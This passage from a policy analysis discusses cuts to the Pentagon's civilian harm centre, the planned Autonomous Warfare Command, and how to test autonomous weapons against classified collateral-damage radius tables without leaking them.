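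Congress required the Pentagon to create the centre. The administration wanted to close it but needed a change in the law to do so, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Wes Bryant, who was the centre's chief of civilian harm assessments until losing the job in the cuts, told Turse that the Pentagon kept part of the programme mostly so that it could claim to be obeying the law. Bryant's job loss means he is not a neutral witness, but the fall in staff numbers comes from the centre's own report.

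The loss affects a CDE test more than it affects the radius tables, because a test needs people who know where families shelter, which buildings they move into and why earlier estimates were wrong. Nine people could advise on a few scenes, but they would struggle to maintain a large library of them covering several countries while doing the rest of the centre's work.

The centre also scrapped a database of civilian-harm records. A test owner needs records like these to see whether real strikes repeat the failures found in simulation, and whether casualty estimates are too low for certain kinds of building. Individual commands may still have their own files, but somebody would have to collect and standardise them.

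The centre has been developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. It could be useful if it can sort thousands of reports by cause, which the earlier assessment forms did not record. It would be much less useful for deciding whether a strike had harmed anyone if it had only aerial footage. Investigators should check a sample of its findings through site visits or interviews with survivors before a tester uses the findings to set the number of civilians in a simulation.

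### The Autonomous Warfare Command

In the same period, the Pentagon has been expanding its organisation for building and using autonomous weapons. In July 2026, Hegseth ordered the creation of a portfolio manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Peniston (2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*) describes as the military's 12th combatant command. The command is meant to fix a purchasing system that is not keeping pace with technology, according to Oliverio (2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*).

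The command does not fully exist yet. Its planners' memo of 30 November, which Vincent obtained, sets a deadline of 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander and a target of 1 October 2027 for beginning initial operations. A new unified command needs authorisation from Congress, although the memo says the defense secretary can delegate available powers if Congress does not pass legislation. The one-sentence mission statement quoted in the memo stresses rapid building, scale and cost, and does not mention testing or civilians. A statement that short is only weak evidence of how the command will treat safety.

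A single command that bought drones for all the services could make a standard easier to apply. It could put the same simulated test into every contract, so developers would not face different rules from the Army and the Navy. However, the command would be a poor choice to set the pass marks, because its leaders would answer for how quickly and cheaply it delivered weapons, and a strict test might delay delivery.

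The new command also exposes a gap in the 2023 directive. The directive assigns detailed design and testing duties to the military services, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies, while other combatant commands are mainly responsible for using weapons properly. The Autonomous Warfare Command is to have "service-like authorities", so it may develop weapons as well as use them. The directive's general testing rules would still apply to those weapons, but the Pentagon should name the new command among the organisations that must carry out those rules.

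### Testing with secret tables

Whoever owns the standard will have to decide how much of it outsiders can use. If a government team tested with the real radius tables, its results would apply directly to the limits that commanders use, but university researchers and civilian-protection groups could not check those results. A public test with substitute radii would let anyone examine the method and repeat the result, though a pass would not show that the weapon kept the real distances.

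Returning only "pass" or "fail", without the margins, would not fully protect the tables. Suppose a developer knows that a radius lies between 0 and 500 metres and can choose where to put the only house in the scene. The developer places it 250 metres from the aimpoint and learns from the verdict which half of the range contains the radius. Each further run halves the range, so nine runs would find the radius to within a metre (500/2⁹ ≈ 0.98).

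The government team should therefore choose the scenes itself and limit how often developers without clearance can submit a weapon. It could return only a total, such as 4 violations in 300 scenes, but engineers need to study individual failures to correct them. When the team finds a failure with the real tables, it could look for the same fault with substitute radii and give that version to the developer. A weapon that ignored a change of fuze, for example, would probably do so with either set of numbers.

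Substitute values are good enough for finding faults such as misread coordinates, expired estimates and missing approvals, but not for judging whether an attack is far enough from a building. If the public radius were 200 metres and the real one 260, an attack 230 metres from a house would pass the public test but fail the restricted one.

Outside testers can make their results more useful by reporting distances as well as verdicts. Suppose that in 300 public runs, the weapon never attacked with a house less than 230 metres from its aimpoint. An official with the real table could see that those attacks met any radius up to 230 metres, without having to reveal the actual figure. If the weapon takes the radius as a setting, testers can try 100, 200 and 400 metres and check that it complies with each one. Such tests would let people without a clearance find faults that the government's team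 had missed, though they would not show how the weapon behaves in untested scenes.
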